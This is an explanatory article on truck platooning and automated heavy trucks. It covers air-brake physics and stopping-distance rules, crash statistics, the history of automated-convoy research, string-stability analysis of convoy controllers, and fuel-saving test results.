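# Truck platooning and autonomous heavy trucks: history, safety evidence and regulation

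## How heavy trucks stop and why they keep apart

Truck platooning means running two or more heavy trucks in a close line, called a platoon or convoy, with a computer controlling the speed and braking of every truck behind the first. The main purpose is to save fuel, since a truck close behind another meets less air resistance. The US National Academies' *Case Study on Truck Platooning* describes the usual arrangement as two or three trucks about 50 feet (15 metres) apart, with a driver in each cab. Engineers have worked on automated convoys for decades, but these have seldom gone beyond trials, while single driverless trucks have entered commercial service.

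A careful truck driver does the opposite of platooning and hangs well back, because a loaded truck takes a long way to stop.

### Weight, air and the length of a stop

On US Interstate highways, a truck with its trailer and cargo may weigh up to 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) without a special permit. At that weight and 65 mph, it carries about 15 megajoules of kinetic energy, about twenty times as much as a 4,000-pound car at the same speed. To stop it, the brakes have to turn most of that energy into heat, enough to boil about 45 litres of tap water.

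Tyre grip grows roughly in step with the load on the tyres, so a heavy truck with strong enough brakes could in principle stop almost as short as a car. In practice, the brakes tend to reach their limit before the tyres do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates how vehicles are built, saw this in tests described in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2013). Its engineers chose a tractor, the powered front unit that pulls a semitrailer, because it had once stopped from 60 mph in 249 feet. When they prepared it for new tests, it needed about 295 feet, and they got it back to 250 by removing ballast. The brakes did not lock all the wheels in any of these tests, as they would have if tyre grip had set the limit.

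A loaded tractor-trailer needs 20 to 40 percent more distance to stop than a car, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The difference grows on wet roads and with badly maintained brakes.

Part of the delay comes from the way the brakes work. A car's pedal pushes on hydraulic fluid, which hardly compresses, so the force reaches the wheels almost at once. Heavy trucks use compressed air. A compressor on the engine fills storage tanks, the pedal opens a valve, and air runs down the lines to a chamber at each braked wheel, where it pushes a rod that forces the brake shoes or pads against a drum or disc. Pressure takes time to build, and Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 121, Revision 5* (2025), which reproduces the US air-brake standard for use in Canada, limits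 that time. Starting from 100 pounds per square inch in the tanks, each chamber on a truck must reach 60 within 0.45 seconds of the pedal's first movement. The limit for an ordinary semitrailer is 0.60 seconds. Releasing the brakes may take longer, up to 0.55 seconds for the truck and 1.20 for the semitrailer.

That standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 121 (FMVSS 121), also sets maximum stopping distances. A typical loaded tractor must stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres). The limit is 310 feet for the heaviest tractors and for loaded trucks built in one piece, and 235 feet for a tractor without a trailer. The tester makes six stops on a high-grip surface, and the vehicle passes if at least one is within the limit. Measurement starts when the brake pedal moves, so the distance excludes the driver's reaction time.

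A federal appeals court struck down earlier limits on truck stopping distances in 1978 over reliability problems, and NHTSA did not set new ones until 1995, in the same package of rules that required antilock brakes. The 1995 limit for loaded tractors was 355 feet. In 2009, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* cut that limit by 30 percent for about 99 percent of tractors. The agency expected the change to save 227 lives a year once every tractor on the road had the better brakes. In the test, the tractor pulls a trailer whose brakes do not work, so the result reflects the tractor's brakes alone. NHTSA acknowledged that this does not directly measure how a tractor and trailer stop on the road, where all the wheels brake.

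How much of the 250 feet comes from the air? NHTSA used a formula that separates the two parts:

S = ½·V·t + V²/(2a) − a·t²/24

Here S is the stopping distance, V the starting speed, t the time the air pressure takes to rise, and a the steady deceleration once it has risen. The formula assumes that deceleration rises linearly from zero to a during t and then stays constant. The first term is the distance the lag adds, equal to driving at full speed for half the rise time. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, and the third is a correction of a couple of inches. With V at 60 mph (88 feet per second), t at 0.45 seconds and S at 250 feet, the deceleration is about 16.8 feet per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity. The lag accounts for about 20 feet and braking for 230.

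Real stops are a little less regular, and in the agency's tests deceleration varied during the stop and rose somewhat near the end. The proportions are still useful, because 20 feet of lag is small compared with a 250-foot stop but large compared with a 50-foot gap between two trucks.

### The half-second gap

At 65 mph a truck covers about 29 metres (95 feet) every second. Engineers often describe following distance as a time gap, the time the following truck takes to reach the point the truck ahead has just left. At that speed, a 50-foot gap is about half a second.

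Suppose the lead truck brakes hard and the driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds. In that time the second truck travels about 44 metres (143 feet), nearly three times the length of the gap, before its brakes begin to work. The lead truck is also still moving, so if both trucks can brake at the rate worked out above, the gap shrinks by only about 6 metres in that time. But the second truck is then going nearly 8 metres per second (17 mph) faster than the first. Because both trucks now slow at the same rate, that difference persists, and they collide about 2.7 seconds after the lead truck began to slow.

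When two trucks brake equally hard from the same speed, the one behind avoids a collision only if its time gap is at least as long as its braking delay. At a half-second gap, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking is one second too late, so trucks can follow this closely only if a machine does the braking.

Assuming that both trucks brake equally well is also generous. The Truck & Engine Manufacturers Association, a trade group, gave NHTSA results for six typical tractors that stopped from 60 mph in 219 to 224 feet, well within the 250-foot limit. A tractor that only just met the limit would need 26 to 31 feet more to stop. If it were following one of those six, it would use up more than half of a 50-foot gap even if both trucks braked at the same instant. The ageing tractor in NHTSA's own tests, whose stopping distance had grown from 249 feet to 295, would have used up nearly all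 of that gap behind a truck that still stopped in 249. These tests used unbraked trailers, so the figures don't predict how a real convoy would behave, but they show the size of the problem. A convoy operator can put the truck with the best brakes at the back, or widen the gap.

### Radar, radio and the levels of automation

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is the simplest system for automatically keeping a gap between trucks. It measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with the truck's own sensors, usually radar, and works the throttle and brakes to hold a set gap. It can respond only after the truck ahead has slowed enough for the sensors to detect. When the lead driver brakes, air must fill the lead truck's brake chambers, the truck must start to slow, and the radar must pick up the change before air begins to flow in the truck behind, so the second truck's brake lag is added to the first's.

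With vehicle-to-vehicle radio (V2V), the lead truck signals that it is braking as soon as the driver presses the pedal, so the follower's brake chambers can start filling while the leader's are still filling. The two trucks' brake lags then overlap and largely cancel. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) that also uses V2V data is called cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC); the National Academies also count satellite positioning among its parts. The trucks still need radar, because a car that moves into the gap between them, known as a cut-in, will probably not be transmitting anything they can use. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate system that does not hold a gap and brakes only when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked enough.

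The usual yardstick for all such systems is a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does | Example on a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Lane departure warning, AEB |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | ACC, CACC |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time | ACC with lane-centring |
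| 3 | Drives, within set limits | Takes over on request | A highway system with a standby driver |
| 4 | Drives, within set limits, and handles its own failures | Nothing while the system drives | A driverless truck on approved routes |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing | None in service |

A system at Level 3 or above is usually called an automated driving system, or ADS. The levels apply to a single vehicle, so a platoon as a whole has no level. In an ordinary platoon, a person drives the lead truck in the normal way, and each follower is at Level 1 because its driver steers while CACC controls speed. If the steering is also automated, the follower is at Level 2. A follower with no driver has to operate at Level 4, since nobody on board can take over.

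At Levels 1 and 2, the driver is supposed to step in when the system makes a mistake. At a half-second gap, the driver mostly can't do this for braking, because reacting to the failure still takes 1.5 seconds. Even a Level 1 platooning truck therefore needs brakes and radio links about as dependable as those of a truck with far more automation.

### The toll of truck crashes

NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) reports that 5,340 people died in 2024 in US crashes involving large trucks (those rated above 10,000 pounds), 2.5 percent fewer than in 2023. An estimated 161,201 were injured. Of those killed, 70 percent were in other vehicles, 17 percent were in the trucks, and about 12 percent were pedestrians, cyclists and others outside any motor vehicle. These are the latest truck figures available. *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, from the trade magazine CCJ, gives an early estimate of 36,640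 deaths on all US roads in 2025, down from 39,254, but no separate count for trucks.

The longer trend is worse than the last two years suggest. IIHS counted 58 percent more deaths in 2024 than at the low of 3,380 in 2009, while the miles that trucks drove rose by only about 14 percent. The recession made 2009 an unusually good year, so the comparison exaggerates the increase, but death rates per mile, which had fallen for decades, did stop falling at about that point.

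Better control of braking and following distance could prevent only some of these crashes, most clearly those in which the truck runs into the vehicle ahead. *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023), a joint proposal by NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, reports an average of about 60,000 of these a year from 2017 to 2019. They made up 11 percent of all crashes involving heavy vehicles, a class that includes buses, and killed 388 people a year, 7.4 percent of all deaths in heavy-vehicle crashes. About half involved vehicles of 26,000 pounds or less, such as delivery trucks, which have little to do with long-distance convoys.

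Most deaths in these crashes happened at the speeds where platoons would run. The striking vehicle was going faster than 55 mph in about 17 percent of the crashes, which accounted for 89 percent of the deaths. It was going 30 mph or slower in more than half of the crashes, which accounted for about 1 percent of the deaths.

Among fatal crashes in 2024 between one large truck and one other vehicle, NHTSA found that the front of the other vehicle hit the rear of the truck in 21.2 percent, while the front of the truck hit the rear of the other vehicle in 6.6 percent. Better brakes on the truck don't help a driver who runs into the back of it. These figures exclude collisions between two large trucks, the kind a failed platoon would produce, which already kill many truckers. IIHS counted 389 truck occupants who died in multi-vehicle crashes in 2024, and 60 percent of them were in a collision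 involving another large truck.

### Who regulates what

In the United States, NHTSA sets minimum performance standards for new vehicles, including FMVSS 121, and manufacturers certify their own trucks without the agency's approval before sale. FMCSA regulates the companies and drivers that use the trucks, including driving hours, driver qualifications and maintenance. Under the 2023 braking proposal, NHTSA would require manufacturers to fit automatic emergency braking, and FMCSA would require trucking companies to keep it working and switched on. The states write most traffic law, including the rules on how closely one vehicle may follow another, so a convoy can meet every federal equipment standard and still be illegal on a particular state's roads. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle against common EU technical requirements before anyone can sell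 it, while member states keep their own traffic rules. Many of those technical requirements come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva whose regulations Japan and dozens of other countries also apply. The United States takes part in the forum but keeps its own standards.

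## The first automated convoys and the control problem, 1950s to 2003

Automated driving began with cars and with equipment in the road. In the 1950s, engineers at General Motors (GM) ran preliminary tests of cars with radio-controlled steering and speed. In 1957, the electronics company RCA and the state of Nebraska buried detector circuits under 400 feet of public highway near Lincoln to sense passing cars and guide them. GM promoted the technology as a comfort, and pictured drivers reading the newspaper over coffee while the car drove down an open freeway.

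By the 1960s, researchers had a more practical aim: fitting more traffic onto crowded highways. The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a review by a committee of independent experts, describes how a group at Ohio State University worked on radio devices in cars and at the roadside. In the late 1970s, the US Department of Transportation paid GM to look for the best design for a fully automated highway, but the funding stopped in 1980.

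### San Diego, 1997

Work on platoons became established in California. The PATH programme, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with the state transport department, dates from 1986, according to AEC Daily, a training site for the building professions. PATH's researchers wanted to raise the capacity of existing lanes. A lane of ordinary traffic carries at most about 2,200 vehicles an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds, and most of that interval is the gap between vehicles. If computers could safely close the gaps, the same lane would carry several times as many cars.

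In 1991, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway, with the first automated road or test track in operation by 1997. The department set up a consortium of nine organisations in 1994, among them GM, PATH, Carnegie Mellon University and Lockheed Martin. It planned to spend about $20 million a year for seven years and wanted the consortium to choose and test one design in that time. Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, reported that the goal was public use by 2020, with up to three times as many cars on existing roads.

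The consortium's computer models gave some support to the idea. In the models, a lane reserved for platoons could carry between 2,300 and 11,000 vehicles an hour, depending mainly on the number of cars in each platoon. A lane reserved for automated cars travelling separately could carry 1,500 to 5,000, and mixing automated cars with ordinary traffic offered little gain. The models assumed only light vehicles and no entrances or exits, so they provide little evidence about trucks.

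In the safety results, platooned cars collided more often at most traffic levels than automated cars that cooperated but kept further apart, though they had fewer high-speed collisions. When two vehicles brake unequally, the difference in their speeds grows with time, so a very close follower hits the vehicle ahead while that difference is still small. The consortium weighed the number of collisions against their speed and judged platoons the safest arrangement above about 3,500 vehicles an hour.

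In August 1997, the consortium held its public demonstration on 7.6 miles of car-pool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego. Eight Buick LeSabres drove in single file, guided by magnets in the pavement, and accelerated, slowed and stopped together. Other teams showed cars and buses that relied on their own sensors, and Ohio State had two cars following radar-reflective tape. The technology worked with members of the public as passengers. But the organisers designed the event to display automation, not to test it, so it produced no data on how often such a system would fail.

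The department announced in December 1997 that it would stop funding the consortium. It was short of research money and now preferred products that could reach drivers sooner, such as collision warnings. Transportation Research Board reviewers agreed with the decision. They thought no group could settle the design of a national automated highway in seven years, and that the consortium could not both promote the idea and judge it. They also found it had tended to stress results that favoured early deployment.

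The deeper problem was that the models predicted large capacity gains only with dedicated lanes, which many state and local officials doubted they could fund or defend politically. Automated cars sharing ordinary lanes needed no new construction, but offered almost none of the extra capacity that justified the programme.

Trucks offered a way round this, because a haulier can equip a whole fleet without waiting for the public to buy automated cars. In the summer of 1997, with its main plan in doubt, the consortium listed truck convoys among the early uses it might pursue instead. One driver would lead several trucks while the other drivers rested, and an alarm would wake the lead driver if he or she grew drowsy. PATH went on to work with convoys of two or three trucks and later measured their fuel savings. But the National Academies found that funding for truck convoys lapsed after the early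 2000s, and the federal highway agency made its first concentrated investment in them only in 2013.

### Europe's electronic tow bar

European engineers started with trucks. *CHAUFFEUR*, Schulze's overview of the project of that name, dates the project's start to 1996, under a European Commission research programme. The central idea was an "electronic tow bar", in which a person drives the first truck and the second follows automatically with no physical link. The follower would control its own engine, brakes and steering, using a camera-type sensor to track the truck ahead and a radio link to communicate with it. The plan called for two trucks, from Daimler-Benz and Iveco, either of which could lead or follow. The project also covered system safety, costs and legal liability. The American consortium had covered liability only briefly.

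According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the project aimed to carry more freight safely on existing roads. It planned to test the tow bar on public roads and study longer platoons on paper, and it developed the tow-bar system. Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, reported in 1999 that DaimlerChrysler expected convoys of automatic trucks to follow a lead truck with a driver within five years. The article also included the view that European politicians would not accept changes to the road network, so the equipment had to go into the trucks.

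The second project, CHAUFFEUR II, ran until 2003 and had two goals. According to CORDIS, one was a "CHAUFFEUR Assistant" that could soon become a product and would follow any vehicle, with or without special equipment, at a safe distance. The other was a complete truck platoon for a test track. Because the Assistant had to work behind vehicles that sent it no data, it could not follow as closely as a truck in a platoon.

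### Why braking grows down the line

When several trucks follow one another automatically, a gentle slowdown at the front can become hard braking at the back, even if every controller works as designed. Engineers call a line string-stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from one truck to the next.

Number the trucks from the front, and let truck i have speed v_i and acceleration a_i. Its computer issues a command u_i, but the engine and brakes take time to deliver it. The usual model is

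τ·(da_i/dt) + a_i = u_i

where τ is the lag. After a sudden command, the truck reaches 63 percent of the requested acceleration in τ seconds and 95 percent in about three times as long.

The controller tries to keep a gap of d + h·v_i, where d is the distance at standstill and h is the time gap. A radar-based system can use this rule:

u_i = k_v·(v_(i−1) − v_i) + k_p·(gap − d − h·v_i)

The first term makes the truck slow down when the truck ahead is going slower. The second makes it slow down when the gap is too short. The designer chooses k_v and k_p, the strengths of the two reactions.

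When k_p is very small, the truck reacts almost entirely to the difference in speed. If k_v is also small, the truck slows too late, its gap becomes too short, and it has to drop below the speed of the truck ahead to reopen the gap. The slowdown is therefore larger for the next truck. Preventing this requires a k_v of at least 1/h. If k_v is large, the controller commands corrections faster than the brakes can deliver them and the truck overshoots, which also amplifies the slowdown. Preventing that requires a k_v of at most 1/(2τ). Both conditions can hold only if h is at least 2τ.

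Reacting more strongly to the gap does not remove the limit, and the general proof also covers the effect of radio. With vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, each truck immediately receives the acceleration of the truck ahead, and its controller adds a term K·a_(i−1) to its command. The gain K lies between 0, where the radio signal has no effect, and 1. If K were 1 or more, a truck whose brakes were quicker than expected would overreact.

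Any pattern of braking is a sum of sine waves, so it is enough to test each frequency ω separately. Differentiating the equation of motion once leaves only speeds in it. From that, the ratio R between the swing in one truck's speed and the swing in the speed of the truck ahead is given by

R² = [(k_p − K·ω²)² + k_v²·ω²] / [(k_p − ω²)² + ω²·(G − τ·ω²)²]

where G stands for k_v + h·k_p. The line is string-stable if R never exceeds 1. Subtracting the top from the bottom and dividing by ω² turns this into

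τ²·ω⁴ + (1 − K² − 2τG)·ω² + [G² − k_v² − 2k_p·(1 − K)] ≥ 0

For very slow disturbances, only the last bracket matters, so it must not be negative. Since G − k_v equals h·k_p, this requires h ≥ 2(1 − K)/(G + k_v).

- If the middle coefficient is zero or positive, G is at most (1 − K²)/(2τ). Because k_v is smaller than G, the sum G + k_v is less than (1 − K²)/τ. Putting this into the condition on h gives h > 2τ(1 − K)/(1 − K²), which simplifies to 2τ/(1 + K).
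- If the middle coefficient is negative, the expression dips as ω rises, and it stays at or above zero only if (1 − K² − 2τG)² ≤ 4τ²·[G² − k_v² − 2k_p·(1 − K)]. Expanding both sides leaves 4τ(1 − K²)·h·k_p ≥ (1 − K² − 2τk_v)² + 8τ²k_p·(1 − K). The squared term cannot be negative, so dropping it gives h ≥ 2τ/(1 + K) again.

Without radio, K is 0 and the limit is 2τ. With radio it falls to 2τ/(1 + K).

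Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, reached the same limits. They also proved the converse, that for any time gap above the limit, some values of k_v and k_p keep the line stable for every lag from zero up to τ. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, found the same two limits for brakes that do nothing for τ seconds and then respond in full, instead of responding gradually.

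Small growth at each truck can compound into a large swing down the convoy. With a lag of 0.5 seconds, a time gap of 0.5 seconds, no radio, and reactions of k_v = 1 and k_p = 0.2, the formula for R gives 10 percent growth at each truck for a speed ripple with a period of about 11 seconds. The second follower's swing is 21 percent larger than the leader's, which its driver might barely notice, but the tenth follower's is 2.6 times as large. Short convoys can also be unstable. Darbha and colleagues cite the engineer Ploeg, who noticed instability in a platoon of three trucks that ran without communication at a time gap of about 0.35 seconds.

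### What the radio buys

Darbha and colleagues take 0.5 seconds as a typical lag for trucks, roughly similar to the federal limits on how long air pressure may take to rise in a truck's brakes. The table gives the shortest stable time gaps for that lag and the distances they represent at 65 mph.

| Information the follower uses | Limit | Time gap | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own radar only (K = 0) | 2τ | 1.0 s | 29 m |
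| Radar and V2V, K = 0.8 | 2τ/(1 + K) | 0.56 s | 16 m |
| Radar and V2V, K close to 1 | τ | 0.5 s | 15 m |

The distances exclude the standstill distance d, which was 5 metres in Darbha and colleagues' simulations. Even without it, a platoon at the usual 50 feet needs a K above 0.9 or some other source of information. With radar alone, the trucks would have to stay about twice as far apart, where the follower saves much less fuel.

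In a convoy of three or more, K applies to the acceleration of the truck directly ahead, which is the leader only for the first follower. A truck that also receives data from trucks further forward can follow more closely. If each truck uses the position, speed and acceleration of the two trucks ahead of it, the lower limit on the time gap can fall to nearly 2τ/3, or about 0.33 seconds in this example. With three trucks ahead, it approaches τ/2, or 0.25 seconds. Using data from more trucks increases radio traffic, and Darbha and colleagues thought two or three trucks a sensible compromise. Keeping a fixed distance at every speed, with no time gap, is harder still. They report that every truck then needs data from the leader itself, and that using data from only a limited number of trucks ahead always fails as the convoy grows.

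Rajamani and Zhu published an earlier design in 2002 in which the truck reacts to the difference between its own acceleration and that of the truck ahead. Darbha and colleagues rewrote this design in their own terms and got a minimum time gap of 2τ/(1 + 2K), where K is here the gain on that difference and can be larger than 1. In this model, the designer can make the time gap as short as they like by raising K. Real brakes are more complicated than a single lag, however, and in a more detailed model too high a gain makes the individual truck unstable, so in practice K has a maximum and h a minimum.

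### Late and lost messages

The derivation assumes that every message arrives instantly. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024) showed in *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* that if messages arrive ℓ seconds late, the limit becomes 2(τ + K·ℓ)/(1 + K). With K at 0.8, a delay of a tenth of a second raises the minimum gap from 0.56 to 0.64 seconds, or from 16 to about 19 metres. If the delay is as long as the brake lag, the limit returns to 2τ and the radio brings no benefit.

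Messages can also be lost. Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings*, found that the minimum time gap then becomes 2τ/(1 + γK), where γ is the share of messages that arrive. They simulated six vehicles with a 0.5-second lag and a K of 0.4, which need a gap of 0.71 seconds if no messages are lost. When messages were lost in bursts and only 40 percent arrived, the formula gave 0.86 seconds. At a gap of 0.75 seconds, spacing errors grew down the line after the leader braked sharply from 25 to 16 metres per second.

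For the truck example above, the same loss rate would raise the minimum gap from 0.56 to 0.76 seconds. If the radio failed completely, the minimum would return to 1.0 second, and the follower would have little more than half the distance it needed. A platooning truck therefore has to detect a failing link quickly and drop back, as it must when another vehicle cuts in.

Vegamoor and colleagues' formula describes average behaviour over many runs, not what happens in a single emergency. The same burst of lost messages matters far more in the half-second after the leader brakes than on an empty road.

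### Emergency stops and the order of the trucks

String stability does not guarantee safety. The usual test limits the total energy of a disturbance, but a collision depends on the largest single error in spacing. Vegamoor and colleagues proved that this error stays under a bound that does not depend on the length of the line. However, the bound rises the harder the leader brakes, and the proof does not show that it stays smaller than the gap between vehicles.

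A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes each truck can deliver the braking its computer requests. This is reasonable in ordinary driving, where trucks use a fraction of their braking power. In an emergency stop, each truck brakes as hard as it can, and the equations above no longer apply. The outcome then depends on which truck can stop in the shorter distance.

If the leader can slow at 6 metres per second squared and the follower at only 5, then from 65 mph the leader stops in about 70 metres and the follower in 84. Even if both start braking at the same instant, the follower uses up 14 metres of its gap, nearly all of the 16 metres that string stability required. The radio removes delay but does not compensate for the follower's weaker brakes.

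If the two trucks swap places, the follower can brake harder than the leader, so it can always match the leader's deceleration with braking power in reserve. That reserve also lets it make up for braking late. If it starts braking half a second after the leader, the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres before their speeds match, and then widens again. With brakes no better than the leader's, the same delay would shrink the gap by 14.5 metres.

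This is why convoy operators usually put the truck with the weakest brakes in front and the one with the strongest at the back. They could instead let a stronger truck lead and limit its braking to what the weakest follower can manage, but the leader would then take longer to stop than it would alone and might hit whatever made it brake. With the weakest truck in front, the limit doesn't lengthen the leader's stopping distance.

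In simulations by Vegamoor and colleagues, lines of vehicles with unequal brakes collided less often with V2V radio than with radar alone, and fewer vehicles were involved. Some risk remained, however, and the right order for the trucks is hard to know because braking ability depends on load, brake temperature, wear and tyre condition. An operator would have to estimate each truck's braking ability before every trip and leave a wider gap wherever the estimate was poor.

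## Fuel savings in truck platoon tests, 2000 to 2017

In tests between 2000 and 2017, engineers measured fuel savings of about 5 to 18 percent for a whole platoon. Much of that spread comes from how they set up the tests. Widening the gaps between trucks for safety may reduce the savings.

### How close following reduces drag

A truck at highway speed pushes air aside, which raises the pressure on its front and leaves low pressure behind its trailer. This pressure difference causes most of the air's drag on the truck. A close follower drives in the wake of the truck ahead, where the air is already moving forward, so it meets slower air and the pressure on its front falls. The leader can gain too, because the truck behind raises the pressure in the gap, which pushes on the back of the leader's trailer. A truck in the middle of a convoy can benefit at both ends.

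At very short gaps, the following truck may lose part of its fuel saving. Air normally speeds up as it curves round the front edges of a cab, which creates low pressure there and pulls the truck slightly forward. This pull is weaker in the slow air just behind another trailer. *Fuel-Economy Testing of a Three-Vehicle Truck Platooning System* (McAuliffe, Croken and colleagues, 2017) cites two computer studies in which the lost pull outweighed the extra shelter as the gap closed. The result depended heavily on the shape of the cab.

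How much fuel a cut in drag saves depends on what else the engine has to overcome. On a level road at a steady speed, the main other load is rolling resistance, the energy the tyres lose as they flex. The power each one takes at the wheels is

drag: ½·ρ·D·v³

rolling resistance: μ·W·v

where ρ is the density of air, D the drag area (the drag coefficient times the frontal area), v the speed, μ the rolling resistance coefficient and W the truck's weight. Take ρ as 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, D as 6 square metres, μ as 0.006, and a truck of 80,000 pounds (about 356,000 newtons) at 65 mph (29 metres per second). Drag then takes about 88 kilowatts and rolling resistance about 62, or 150 in all. Cutting the drag by 20 percent saves about 18 kilowatts, which is 12 percent of the power at the wheels.

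The values for air, drag area and tyres are close to those McAuliffe and colleagues used for a modern American tractor-trailer. A 20 percent cut is plausible but somewhat generous. In *The Limits of Drag Behavior for Two Bluff Bodies in Tandem*, Browand and Hammache (2004) measured total savings of 15 to 20 percent for realistic model trucks in a wind tunnel, at a spacing equal to about 6 metres on the road.

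The example also assumes still air and an engine equally efficient at the lower load, and ignores the power used by auxiliary equipment such as the cooling fan, water pump and alternator. Browand, McArthur and Radovich (2004), in *Fuel Saving Achieved in the Field Test of Two Tandem Trucks*, allowed 40 horsepower (30 kilowatts) for this equipment. Adding that load to the example reduces the saving from 12 percent to about 10.

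Weight and speed also change the percentage. If the same truck runs empty at 14 tonnes, rolling resistance takes only 24 kilowatts, and the same cut in drag saves nearly 16 percent. If it runs fully loaded at 55 mph, drag is a smaller share of the total and the saving is about 10 percent. A test with empty trailers therefore produces a higher percentage than a haulier would see with full ones, even if the drag reduction is identical.

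### Tests on runways and tracks

Europe's CHAUFFEUR project, which developed the "electronic tow bar", published one of the first fuel-saving results for trucks. Two part-loaded trucks drove at 50 mph with gaps of 7 to 14 metres. At 10 metres, the follower used about 20 percent less fuel than a similar truck driving alone, and the leader used about 6 percent less.

California's PATH programme ran its first two-truck fuel tests in late 2003, on a disused airfield runway at Crows Landing. A laser on the second truck measured the gap and a computer held it to within a few centimetres, while the drivers steered. The runway was too short for long runs at speed, so Browand and colleagues could compare fuel use only over about 340 metres in the middle, which the trucks crossed in 14 seconds at 55 mph. They averaged runs in both directions to cancel the effects of the slope and most of the wind.

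At a gap of 10 metres, the leader saved 6 percent and the follower 10 percent. At 3 to 4 metres, the leader saved about 9 percent and the follower 11 or 12 percent. A lone truck's fuel use varied by 4 to 5 percent from run to run, which is large relative to these savings. The team called its data reliable but "not of particularly high quality".

Japan's Energy ITS project, which ran from 2008 to 2012, tested three 25-ton trucks at 50 mph. McAuliffe and colleagues report that the platoon saved 18 percent of its fuel at a gap of 4.7 metres and 9 percent at 20 metres. The leader always saved the least. The middle truck saved the most at gaps under 15 metres, and the last truck did at 15 metres and beyond. In the Japanese team's simulation of a 4-metre gap, the middle truck's drag fell by half and the other two trucks' drag fell by more than 20 percent.

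At 50 mph, a gap of 4.7 metres lasts about a fifth of a second. That is well under the roughly half a second needed for string stability in the earlier example of a truck with slow air brakes. Energy ITS's 18 percent saving is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for highway freight.

Other groups focused on pairs of trucks. They included Al Alam and colleagues (2010), from the Swedish truck maker Scania and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which tested a system from the startup Peloton Technology. *Effect of Platooning on Fuel Consumption of Class 8 Vehicles* (Lammert et al., 2014) describes the laboratory's test, which varied speed, gap and weight. McAuliffe and colleagues compared this work with other two-truck studies and found broad agreement at gaps above about 10 metres, where the follower usually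 saved more fuel than the leader. At shorter gaps, the results conflicted. In several studies, including the laboratory's, the leader's saving kept growing as the gap closed while the follower's shrank.

Auburn University in Alabama found the same pattern when it tested a pair of trucks with Peloton's system at gaps of 30 to 150 feet. The follower's fuel saving peaked at 10.24 percent at 50 feet (15 metres) and was smaller at 30 feet, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA Research and Technology Evaluation* (2021), a review of the agency's own platooning research. The evaluation reports a 5.27 percent cut in the leader's fuel use at 30 feet. It also describes the leader's efficiency as declining at close range, but this is probably an error, since both the mechanism and the other tests point to a saving.

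### The Canadian tests of 2016

The most careful measurements came from tests on a track at Blainville, Quebec, in October 2016. Canada's National Research Council ran the tests with funding from Transport Canada, and PATH supplied three Volvo trucks with cooperative adaptive cruise control. In each run, the trucks drove 64 miles (103 kilometres) at gaps of 0.6 to 1.5 seconds, which McAuliffe and colleagues expected drivers to find comfortable.

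A fourth truck, the control, circled the same track well away from the platoon. The team weighed a removable fuel tank from every truck before and after each run. They divided each test truck's fuel use by the control truck's, so that changes in wind or temperature would affect both and largely cancel out. The saving was the fall in this ratio compared with runs in which the trucks drove about a mile apart.

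The control was necessary because its own fuel use varied by more than 7 percent between runs at the same speed, about as much as platooning saved. Even with the control, the results for the whole platoon were uncertain by about one percentage point either way.

The table sets the Canadian results beside the earlier ones. The platoon figure for CHAUFFEUR is a simple average of its two trucks.

| Test | Trucks and speed | Weight of each truck | Gap | Leader | Second truck | Third truck | Whole platoon |
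|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAUFFEUR | 2 at 50 mph | Part-loaded | 10 m | 6% | About 20% | – | About 13% |
| PATH, 2003 | 2 at 55 mph | 15 t | 10 m | 6% | 10% | – | 8% |
| PATH, 2003 | 2 at 55 mph | 15 t | 3–4 m | 9% | 11–12% | – | 10–11% |
| Energy ITS | 3 at 50 mph | 25 t | 4.7 m | Least | Most | Between | 18% |
| Energy ITS | 3 at 50 mph | 25 t | 20 m | Least | Between | Most | 9% |
| Canada, standard trailers | 3 at 65 mph | 29 t | 44 m | 0.0% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
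| Canada, standard trailers | 3 at 65 mph | 29 t | 17 m | 0.3% | 7.4% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| Canada, empty trailers | 3 at 65 mph | 14 t | 17 m | 1.4% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| Canada, streamlined trailers | 3 at 65 mph | 29 t | 17 m | 1.0% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 7.6% |

The lead truck saved almost no fuel in the Canadian tests, which fits an industry survey of earlier tests that found savings for the leader only at gaps below about 15 to 18 metres. If the second truck was too far back to help the first, the third was also too far back to help the second. McAuliffe and colleagues think the third truck saved the most because it drove in the combined wake of two trucks, where the air moves forward faster than it does behind a single truck.

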